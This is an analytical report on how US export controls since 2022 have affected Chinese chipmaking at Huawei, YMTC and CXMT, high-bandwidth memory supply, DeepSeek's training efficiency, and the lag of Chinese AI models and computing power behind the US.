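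The 60 percent growth also overstates the rise in output if prices went up. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei recently raised the price of its newest AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce. If every chip's price had risen that much for the whole year, Huawei could have reached its forecast without making more chips.

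Packaging and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory probably keep Huawei from making more AI chips, since wafer supply alone does not explain the shortfall. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910B's size. At a 40 percent yield, 32 of them work, which is enough for sixteen 910Cs. Huawei would then need only about 3,100 wafers a month to make 600,000 910Cs a year, a small part of the capacity that CSIS's sources described. Phone processors compete for the same production lines, and 60 million of them at a 50 percent yield would take about 18,000 wafers a month. But Huawei could make fewer phones and more AI chips if nothing else held it back.

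### Ascend and Nvidia chips compared

The table uses the companies' announced specifications. For the 950DT these are the ones Huawei gave in September 2025.

| Chip | Year of first volume sales | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,824 | 3.35 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | About 12,500 | 3.2 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | About 56,000 | 8 TB/s |
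| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2026 | About 8,000 | 4 TB/s |

The 910C's rated processing speed is nearly 80 percent of the H100's, but Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, puts its performance at running language models at 60 to 70 percent of the H100's. Nvidia's software, which programmers have refined for much longer, probably accounts for some of the difference.

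The 950DT is about a seventh as fast as the B300 by BIS's measure. It is also slower than the 910C, which is unusual for a successor. It has more memory bandwidth than the 910C and supports 8-bit and 4-bit number formats that AI developers increasingly use, so it may still be the better chip for running models. But its lower speed would also make sense if Huawei was running out of TSMC's dies and had to design a chip that Chinese fabs could make in quantity.

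Huawei has said that each new generation will double computing power. The Ascend 960, due in 2027, would then have a total processing performance of about 16,000, matching Nvidia's H100 five years after that chip began shipping. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has moved the training version of the 960 forward by three quarters, but it admits that supply cannot keep up with demand.

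Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 910Cs and has about 1.7 times the 16-bit processing speed of an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that it also uses about four times as much power. China has plenty of electricity, so this may not be a serious obstacle. The number of chips required is a bigger problem, because Huawei cannot make enough of them. The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek still train their models largely on Nvidia chips, then run them on domestic ones. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data center in Inner Mongolia to run its models.

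Nvidia is also far ahead in volume. Its data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, or nearly $1.2 billion a day. Huawei's forecast for all of 2026 equals about ten days of that revenue. Nvidia charges more for its chips, but they are also much faster, so the revenue gap overstates the gap in computing power only slightly, if at all. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that the chips Huawei made that year would have about 5 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and that the share would fall to 4 percent in 2026.

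Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu said in September 2026 that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report based on The Register. Huawei has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible after two years in which either the US or the Chinese government blocked most of Nvidia's sales there.

### What Chinese companies would have made without the rules

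Miller argues that the controls held back Chinese chipmaking enormously. Without them, he says, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and would probably have bought many more with government money. It would then have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC and far ahead of Samsung and Intel. He points to older types of chip, where Chinese companies had free access to equipment and expanded so fast that Western firms cut back their investment.

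This account of American policy since 2018 is persuasive, but most of it depends on the 2019 block on EUV exports to China. BIS was also refusing most licenses for SMIC's most advanced fabs before October 2022. The 2022 and 2023 rules probably slowed the growth of 7 nm production and made it more expensive, but they are not the only reason SMIC has not become a second TSMC.

SMIC's earlier plans give some idea of the size of the effect. In 2020 it was aiming for 35,000 wafers a month at 14 nm by the end of 2022, and an investment firm reported that it planned another 35,000 at 7 nm, with no date. CSIS's source put the actual total for both at 35,000 a month in 2023, half the planned 70,000. The shortfall is consistent with Miller's argument, but it could also reflect the December 2020 listing, which came after SMIC had made those plans, and chipmakers' ordinary tendency to miss their targets.

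Critics argue that Chinese companies would have kept buying from Nvidia if they could, and that the controls pushed them to Huawei. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that the controls led China to commit further to its subsidized chip programs. According to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from over 95 percent to under 60 percent, while China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10 percent in 2020 to 41 percent in 2025.

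There is good evidence that buyers preferred Nvidia. In 2024 they bought around a million of its cut-down H20s, while Huawei made perhaps 200,000 Ascends. If H100s had been on sale, Huawei would very likely have sold fewer Ascends. But Huawei's big gains came in 2025 and 2026, when Beijing was also keeping Nvidia's chips out. A government willing to do that to support its own industry might have reserved part of the market for Huawei even without American controls.

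The two arguments are compatible, because the rules made advanced chips harder to manufacture in China and easier to sell there. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, extra demand mostly raises prices, as happened with the 950DT. The higher profits pay for research and new fabs, so the benefit to Huawei comes later and could outlast the controls. Through 2026 the limits on production appear to have mattered more than the added demand, since Chinese companies were still short of chips after four years of effort and heavy subsidy.

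Miller's side would gain support if records showed that SMIC delayed fabs because it lacked a particular American machine or part, or if 7 nm chips stayed scarce while Chinese production of older chips, for which equipment is easier to get, grew quickly. Evidence that Huawei, SMIC or the Chinese government raised planned investment above existing budgets soon after October 2022 would support the critics. The best test would be what Chinese companies bought when both governments let them buy Nvidia's chips freely. If they kept ordering Ascends in large numbers, the controls would have given Huawei a market that it could hold without them, but if they went back to Nvidia, that would show that Huawei's sales depended on the restrictions.

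## Memory chips from YMTC and CXMT

The October 2022 rule set thresholds for memory as well as processors, at 128 layers for NAND flash and an 18 nm half-pitch for DRAM. China's one large NAND maker is Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), in Wuhan, and its one large DRAM maker is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), in Hefei. Both now produce chips well beyond the thresholds. Chinese companies are much weaker in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI chips need and which BIS did not restrict as a product until December 2024.

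### YMTC in 2022

YMTC was already making NAND above the threshold when BIS set it. In November 2022 TechInsights found a 232-layer YMTC chip in a Chinese solid-state drive. TechInsights' *YMTC’s Xtacking 3.0, first to 200+ layers* (2022) identified it as the first NAND on the market with more than 200 layers. NAND wafers spend months in the fab, so YMTC must have started making the chip before October 7.

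Among YMTC's rivals, Micron had announced mass production of a 232-layer chip in July 2022, SK Hynix planned to start making 238-layer chips in the first half of 2023, and Samsung was still preparing its own version, according to eeNews Europe's *China’s YMTC confirms lead in 3D NAND flash memory*. YMTC was therefore level with these three leaders in technology, or a few months ahead, though it made far fewer chips. BIS had set its threshold at just over half of YMTC's layer count, so the rule could only push the company back or stop it from expanding.

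The controls initially stopped YMTC's expansion. In 2020 the company had broken ground on a second plant, which was expected to cost $15 billion and triple its capacity. The plant was due to open in late 2022, but in early 2023 it had electrical equipment and no chipmaking machines, according to *US sanctions derail China chipmakers’ expansion plans*, a Nikkei Asia report reprinted by Communications Today. Engineers from American toolmakers had left in October 2022. *China’s top memory chip maker YMTC slashes equipment orders amid US sanctions* reports, citing one source, that YMTC also cancelled up to 70 percent of its orders from Naura, a Chinese toolmaker. One likely reason is that Chinese etchers were of little use to YMTC without the American tools needed to complete a production line.

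In December 2022 BIS put YMTC on the Entity List, which extended the license requirement to everything under US jurisdiction. But the American engineers had left two months earlier, so the October rule alone caused the first disruption.

YMTC's job cuts are weaker evidence that the controls hurt the company, because the whole memory industry was in a slump. YMTC cut 5 to 10 percent of its payroll in January 2023, according to Caixin's *Yangtze Memory Kicks Terminated Workers Out of Apartments* (2023). But Samsung's operating profit fell 69 percent in the last quarter of 2022, and Micron, which faced no such restrictions, was also cutting about 10 percent of its staff.

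### YMTC since 2023

TrendForce warned that YMTC could be out of the advanced NAND market by 2024, according to eeNews Europe's *YMTC laying off 10% of workforce*. Instead, YMTC released a new 232-layer chip in July 2023 that stored 19.8 gigabits per square millimeter, more than any other NAND on sale, according to TechInsights' *China Does It Again*. TechPowerUp reported that YMTC was shipping a 292-layer chip by early 2025. AsiaAI.FYI's *YMTC Prepares Shanghai IPO for AI NAND Pivot* (2026) gives 267 layers for its current technology. The two figures probably describe the same generation, with the higher one including layers that do not store data.

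YMTC's designs made it less dependent on the best tools. A fab makes NAND by depositing layers of thin film and etching narrow holes through all of them, and deeper holes need better etchers. YMTC builds two shorter stacks, one on top of the other, so a 232-layer chip needs holes through only 116 layers at a time. TechPowerUp's *YMTC Develops 128 and 232-Layer Xtacking 4.0 NAND Memory Chips* (2023) presented this as a way to comply with the US rules. That is doubtful because BIS's threshold is based on the number of layers in the chip, however the fab assembles them. But the technique does let YMTC add layers with less capable machines. YMTC also makes the memory cells and the control circuits on separate wafers and bonds them. Kwon (2026) describes this as another way to get more from its existing equipment in *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위*.

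YMTC also kept buying foreign tools. It was among the 30 largest customers of the five leading toolmakers between 2022 and 2024, according to The Standard's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies*. That period includes nine months before the rule, but Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could supply some restricted companies afterward.

Kwon reports that the research firm Counterpoint estimates YMTC supplied 16.5 percent of the world's NAND in the second quarter of 2026. That put it third, behind Samsung and SK Hynix and ahead of Micron and Japan's Kioxia. *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진* (Hwang, 2026) gives an earlier Counterpoint figure of 14 percent for the same quarter. YMTC ranked only fifth by revenue because it sells fewer of the expensive drives that data centers use.

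Demand from AI data centers has funded much of this recovery. In the first quarter of 2026, the revenue of YMTC's parent company was about three times its quarterly average for 2025. Most of that increase came from a 173 percent rise in YMTC's average price, while the volume it sold grew by only about 9 percent. The parent plans to raise 33 billion yuan (nearly $5 billion) on the Shanghai stock exchange. DIGITIMES's *YMTC to more than double capacity with new fabs* reports that a third plant is nearly complete and that YMTC plans two more, each with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month. The rule delayed YMTC's growth, perhaps by a year or more, but did not force the company below 128 layers or keep it small.

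### CXMT and the 18 nm threshold

CXMT was close to the DRAM threshold in October 2022. Nikkei reported that the rule already covered CXMT's technology and that the company had delayed opening its second plant from 2023 to 2024 or 2025 at the earliest.

Chipmakers label recent DRAM generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and so on, each denser than the last. By early 2025 TechInsights had found CXMT chips on sale that were equivalent to 1z, at about 16 nm. In September 2026 CXMT announced mass production of its next generation, G5, with a half-pitch of 11.95 nm. *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production* (Zhang and Tao, 2026), which reported the announcement in the state-owned Global Times, gives no yield. But even the 2025 chips, which outsiders have examined, are more advanced than BIS's threshold.

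CXMT prints G5 with quadruple patterning because it has no EUV machines. *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a SemiAnalysis report by Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), notes that Micron also made its 1a generation without EUV.

The same analysis expects CXMT's capacity to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 265,000 a year earlier. Micron would have about 385,000, SK Hynix 595,000 and Samsung 720,000. But CXMT gets less memory from each wafer. In 2025 it had about 13 percent of the world's DRAM capacity but shipped only 9 percent of the memory, about a third less per wafer than its competitors. Its DDR5, the current standard memory for computers, costs over 30 percent more per bit to make than theirs. High prices hide this disadvantage for now. In the first quarter of 2026 CXMT shipped 11 percent more memory than in the previous quarter, at prices 57 percent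 higher.

The sources of CXMT's machines are only partly known. BIS did not put CXMT on the Entity List alongside YMTC, so American companies could still supply its production lines that were less advanced than the 18 nm threshold. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could sell it equipment for more advanced lines, at least until their own governments' controls took effect, and CXMT has reportedly stockpiled scanners. In *CXMT's growth ceiling arrives early as US export restrictions tighten*, Tsai and Li expected in late 2025 that tighter controls would limit CXMT's investment in equipment, but the forecast for 2026 does not yet show such a limit.

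CXMT laid the foundations of its success before the controls, though critics could point to it as a company that restrictions pushed to succeed. In 2019 it licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. It also hired engineers who had worked at Qimonda, Micron and Samsung. State investors, led by the city of Hefei, funded it through nearly a decade of losses. According to DIGITIMES, South Korean prosecutors also allege that CXMT set up a project in 2016 to obtain Samsung's DRAM technology.

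### The gap with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron

| | Position in October 2022 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| YMTC (NAND) | 232 layers; level with the leaders or slightly ahead | 267 to 292 layers; about two years behind SK Hynix, which began making 321 layers in late 2024 |
| CXMT (DRAM) | About 18 nm; six years behind Samsung, which reached that level in 2016 | Equivalent to 1a; five and a half years behind Micron, which began shipping 1a in early 2021 |
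| CXMT (HBM) | No production | First small quantities of HBM3E; SK Hynix began mass production in early 2024 |

YMTC has lost ground in technology while gaining customers. It is closer to Samsung and Micron, whose 2024 chips had fewer than 300 layers, than to SK Hynix. CXMT is about as far behind in manufacturing as it was before the rule. In early 2025, DIGITIMES put the gap at only three years, but it was comparing when Chinese and South Korean companies began selling DDR5. A company can make DDR5 on an older process, at a higher cost.

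### How HBM works

To make HBM, a manufacturer drills thousands of tiny vertical channels through thinned DRAM dies, fills the channels with metal and bonds 8 or 12 dies into a stack. Several stacks sit beside the processor on an interposer, a base with very dense wiring. These many short connections carry far more data per second than the wires on an ordinary circuit board.

Huawei's Ascend 950PR apparently uses a cheaper type of DRAM instead of high-bandwidth memory. It holds 128 gigabytes, as much as the older 910C, but reads data at 1.6 TB/s, half the 910C's speed. With a model that takes up 70 gigabytes, generating each token would take at least 44 milliseconds on the 950PR and 22 on the 910C. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR mainly for processing prompts, which depends less on memory speed.

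Taller stacks also fail more often, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 95.6 percent chance of success, 70 percent of 8-layer stacks will work but only 58 percent of 12-layer ones.

### Purchases before the December 2024 control

The 2022 and 2023 rules restricted equipment for advanced DRAM fabs in China but let foreign companies sell HBM there. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all HBM. BIS restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, almost 26 months after the first rule, and used the foreign direct product rule to cover the two South Korean companies. According to Wang and colleagues, the control applies to HBM2E, which was several years old by then, and anything better.

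The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the control took effect, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that they bought 11.4 million from Samsung alone, according to Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*. At eight stacks per chip, that would supply about 1.4 million Ascend 910Cs.

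Some HBM still reaches China despite the export controls. Intermediaries in other countries ship partly assembled products that the rules do not treat as finished AI chips, and Chinese companies remove the memory and use it in their own processors, according to Wang and colleagues. HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

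### CXMT's attempt to make HBM

CXMT began with HBM2, an older generation, and had sent samples of HBM3 to Huawei by October 2025. In April 2026, DIGITIMES reported that mass production of HBM3 was unlikely that year. CXMT then moved to HBM3E. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that CXMT was making small quantities. In late October, Reuters' sources expected limited production within two months.

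Only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E works, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, according to the same sources. One of them said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. Samsung was already selling HBM4.

The 2022 rule probably contributed to these poor yields. Wang and colleagues call stacking the main obstacle, but in their model of CXMT's HBM3, only 35 percent of the DRAM dies are good enough, while 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly. CXMT therefore loses more in the fab, where the equipment controls are tighter, than in packaging. Inexperience with HBM may explain part of the loss at both stages.

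CXMT also has little commercial reason to make HBM. A wafer used for ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as much memory as one used for HBM, and the profit margin is higher. At the end of 2025 CXMT was using only about 2 percent of its capacity for HBM, and its share prospectus does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to push CXMT to make more.

Epoch AI estimates how many Ascend chips each source of memory will allow Huawei to make in 2026.

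| Source of memory | Ascend chips |
|---|---|
| Cheaper DRAM instead of HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled before the control or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 240,000 figure may be too high. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT expands HBM production sixfold during 2026. It also assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, so HBM3E that CXMT starts making in November would go into chips in 2027. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and calculates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power, through 2028. The shortage is already raising prices. Reuters reports that Huawei and three other Chinese designers have increased their prices by 20 to 50 percent.

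### Restricting machines or restricting memory

In 2022, BIS restricted the equipment for making all advanced memory but did not restrict high-bandwidth memory itself, which China could not make and its AI chips could not easily do without. The NAND threshold would have done little to limit AI even if it had worked, because a data center can store the same data on more chips with fewer layers. Equipment controls also take effect slowly. YMTC and CXMT already had machines, could buy more from other countries and could use older ones in new ways.

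The ban on HBM sales required only three companies to comply, and it began to limit Chinese output within about two years, once buyers had used up most of their stockpile. That stockpile held roughly 160 million gigabytes, if its stacks were like the 16-gigabyte ones in the 910C. This is about seven times the Chinese HBM that Epoch AI expects Huawei to use in 2026. If BIS had imposed the ban in October 2022, buyers would have had little time to stockpile, and Huawei would probably have made far fewer Ascends in 2024 and 2025, even with the dies it obtained from TSMC.

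An earlier ban would also have given CXMT a reason to develop HBM sooner. CXMT began around 2024 and, after about two years of work, still discards most of the HBM it makes, so even if it had started two years earlier, it could hardly have replaced 10 million foreign stacks by 2025.

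## DeepSeek and the gap in computing power

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. R1 was built on an earlier model, V3, which DeepSeek said cost under $6 million to train. Many commentators took this as proof that the chip controls had failed. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes their argument that if efficient design can replace huge numbers of the newest chips, a policy of withholding those chips rests on a false assumption. The argument challenges aim 3, limiting Chinese AI and supercomputing.

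### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek (2024) reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 57 days, a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

The figure covers only the official training run and excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and its experiments with designs and data. Buying the chips would also cost far more than renting them for two months. The 2,048 chips would cost about $55 million at the US price of an H100, which is about $27,000. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, but DeepSeek has not confirmed this.

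The V3 report gives no cost for R1. In a September 2025 paper in Nature, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, using 512 H800s. That is in addition to the $5.576 million for V3.

The chip-hours are plausible. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

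*6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations*

To finish training in 2.788 million chip-hours, each chip would have to perform about 330 trillion operations a second, a third of the H800's top speed with 16-bit numbers. Large training runs commonly reach that fraction of top speed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a different formula and gets 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure.

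*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better despite taking 11 times as many GPU hours to train (30.84 million) on faster H100s. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as V3 uses. V3's mixture-of-experts design can therefore explain most of the difference in training hours. Google researchers had published work on such models years earlier.

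### How DeepSeek reduced data transfer

A mixture-of-experts model reduces calculation but increases traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread V3's experts across 64 chips in eight servers. For each token, the model selects eight experts, and the chips have to send intermediate results to those experts and collect the outputs. Chips could exchange data at 160 GB/s within a server but only 50 GB/s between servers. Without changes, the chips would have spent about as much time moving data as calculating.

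DeepSeek's engineers dealt with this in several ways:

- They limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The data crosses the slow link once for each server, and the faster internal link passes it on to the right chips.
- They had each chip work on two batches at once, so that it calculates with one while the other's data is in transit.
- They sent much of the data as 8-bit numbers, which take half as long to transfer as 16-bit ones.
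- They saved enough memory to avoid splitting individual calculations among several chips, a common method that needs constant communication.

This took time to program and used some of the hardware. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, about 15 percent, for communication.

The October 2022 rule only partly caused the problem. Nvidia had slowed the link inside the server to comply with the rule, but the 50 GB/s links between servers were also typical of H100 systems. American developers face the same bottleneck, and they can copy DeepSeek's solutions because it published them.

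### H800s as evidence about the rules

The H800 was legal to sell in China until October 2023, so V3 shows that the October 2022 rule left Chinese companies with chips good enough to train a model close to the best American ones. BIS had reached much the same conclusion about the chips more than a year before V3 came out.

V3 is weak evidence about the October 2023 rules because they stopped new sales of the H800 but did not affect chips already in China. Other developers also kept using their H800s. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2,016 H800s for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and 512 for part of the training of MiniMax-M1. Both models came out in 2025, more than a year after the sales ended.

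An old stock of chips becomes less useful as leading models need more computing power. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that the American company xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take more than 20 years to perform that many. The 2023 rules could therefore greatly affect later models, even though they could not affect V3.

Chinese developers have described the shortage themselves. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." In December 2025 DeepSeek said its V3.2 model had gaps in general knowledge because it had used less computing power in training. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing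 power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20 percent.

A company that wants investors and customers has little reason to advertise such a weakness, so these statements are fairly good evidence that the shortage is real. They do not show how much of it the 2022 and 2023 rules caused, because by January 2026 both governments had also blocked sales of the H20, and demand for AI chips exceeded supply everywhere.

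### The chips behind newer models

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and by November researchers were also using a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, according to *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026). In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which BIS has never allowed companies to sell to China. The official gave no public proof. If the claim is true, V4 is stronger evidence about smuggling and enforcement than about Chinese hardware.

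Chinese chips have a larger role in running the finished models. Tao reports that vLLM Ascend, an open-source software project, supports V4 Pro on several Huawei systems. Some training has also moved to Huawei's chips. Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which develops the GLM models, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator entirely on Huawei chips, though image generators are usually much smaller than leading language models.

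Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters and that Moonshot called it the world's largest open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. At 4 bits each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of eleven Ascend 910Cs. China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory therefore makes a model this large expensive to offer to many users.

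### How far Chinese models lag

The most detailed public tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the Commerce Department, as BIS does. CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, chosen to fit the results as well as possible:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))*

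In April 2026 CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have a 93 percent chance. CAISI found that the American model closest to V4 Pro in ability was GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI also used tests with unpublished questions, which developers cannot train for. On one of these, a programming test called PortBench, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On three public mathematics tests, the two models were within 3 percentage points of each other. CAISI's estimate is more reliable than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, although its department has an interest in the outcome.

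In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Toward the end of the year, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that the lag could grow to nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and American efforts to stop Chinese companies from training on the output of US models.

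| Measure | Lag behind US models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capabilities index, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, on CAISI's tests | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, on CAISI's cyber tests only | About 4 months |

Reports that express the gap as a percentage make it look much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in spring 2026 (The Next Web, *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap*, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record low of 3 percent in October. These percentages tend to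 shrink as tests become too easy, because two models that both score near 100 percent look almost equal.

The gap is larger on harder tests. In July, British and American government testers scored Kimi K3 at 32.2 percent on its ability to carry out cyberattacks, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that in early December the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's general index, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65. The gap had been 4 points in January. Artificial Analysis had since made the test harder and given more weight to unpublished questions, which may account for part of the change. But new models also widened the gap, since the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1 in little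 more than a month before the article.

The lag has probably shrunk since 2022, though no single measure covers the whole period. In August 2022 Zhipu released GLM-130B, which did slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-3 in its developers' tests. GPT-3 was then more than two years old. R1 came out four months after OpenAI's preview of o1. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, only matched a Google model from March 2025 on Epoch AI's index, a lag of eight months. The lag seems to have stopped shrinking since R1, and it may have grown in late 2026.

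This is poor evidence that the rules had no effect. China entered 2022 with many researchers and large internet companies that had barely begun to spend on language models. They were likely to catch up quickly once ChatGPT appeared, and might have come closer still with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

### American and Chinese computing power

The hardware gap is much larger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI systems it identified, and China 15 percent. The data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and Chinese owners have reason to hide their systems, so the five-to-one ratio is rough.

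New chips will change that ratio. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that favors strict controls, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, legally or otherwise. It estimated that the ratio would fall below 4 if Washington approved the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia wanted to sell in China. The actual ratio for 2026 is probably between these figures, because Washington refused to allow Blackwell sales but some H200s and smuggled chips reached China.

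Huawei's output will not close the gap soon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that the total computing power of Huawei's output will fall to 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027, even if Huawei makes 4 million AI chips that year. That is five times as many as the article assumes for 2025.

In 2022 the Chinese government launched a national network to make better use of the country's existing computing power by pooling it, with a target of 300 exaflops by 2025, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. If the target refers to 16-bit calculations, that equals about 300,000 H100s. Pooling distant data centers helps more with running models than with training them, because training needs fast links between chips.

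### Rhodium's scenarios to 2030

In December 2026, Rhodium Group modeled how the gap would change under two US policies. It compared the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

Under a transactional policy, Washington would let Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud companies. Strict enforcement, the package described earlier, would target smuggling, remote access and H200 licenses, and would raise the American lead in computing power in 2027 from about 6:1 to 12:1. The 2030 results depend heavily on how fast Chinese chip production grows.

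| US policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement more than triples the 2030 lead if Chinese production grows slowly, but raises it by only two-thirds if production grows quickly. Chip controls therefore increase the lead much more if the controls on chipmaking equipment also work.

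The table can also support the critics. If strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow quickly, and a transactional policy would have kept it slow, the American lead in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either policy. Strict enforcement would then have gained the United States only a few years of greater advantage, though those years could still matter a great deal if AI advances quickly during them.

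Both scenarios assume that the government can close the routes that smugglers and cloud companies have used since 2022. Rhodium thinks a mix of the two policies is more likely than either one alone.

### Why the gap in models is smaller

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026) rates China as equal to the advanced democracies in AI models but far behind in chips and cloud computing. Both can be true partly because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 120 times as much computing to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, yet it scored only 2.4 points higher on Epoch's index. That is about two months of progress, since Epoch finds that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year. GPT-5 scored 5 points higher than Kimi K2 Thinking with perhaps 16 times the computing, which shows that American developers also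 differ widely in efficiency.

Companies that follow the leaders also need less computing power to reach the same level. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A Chinese developer eight months behind would need about half as much as the American company that reached that level first. Followers can get many of these methods free from published research.

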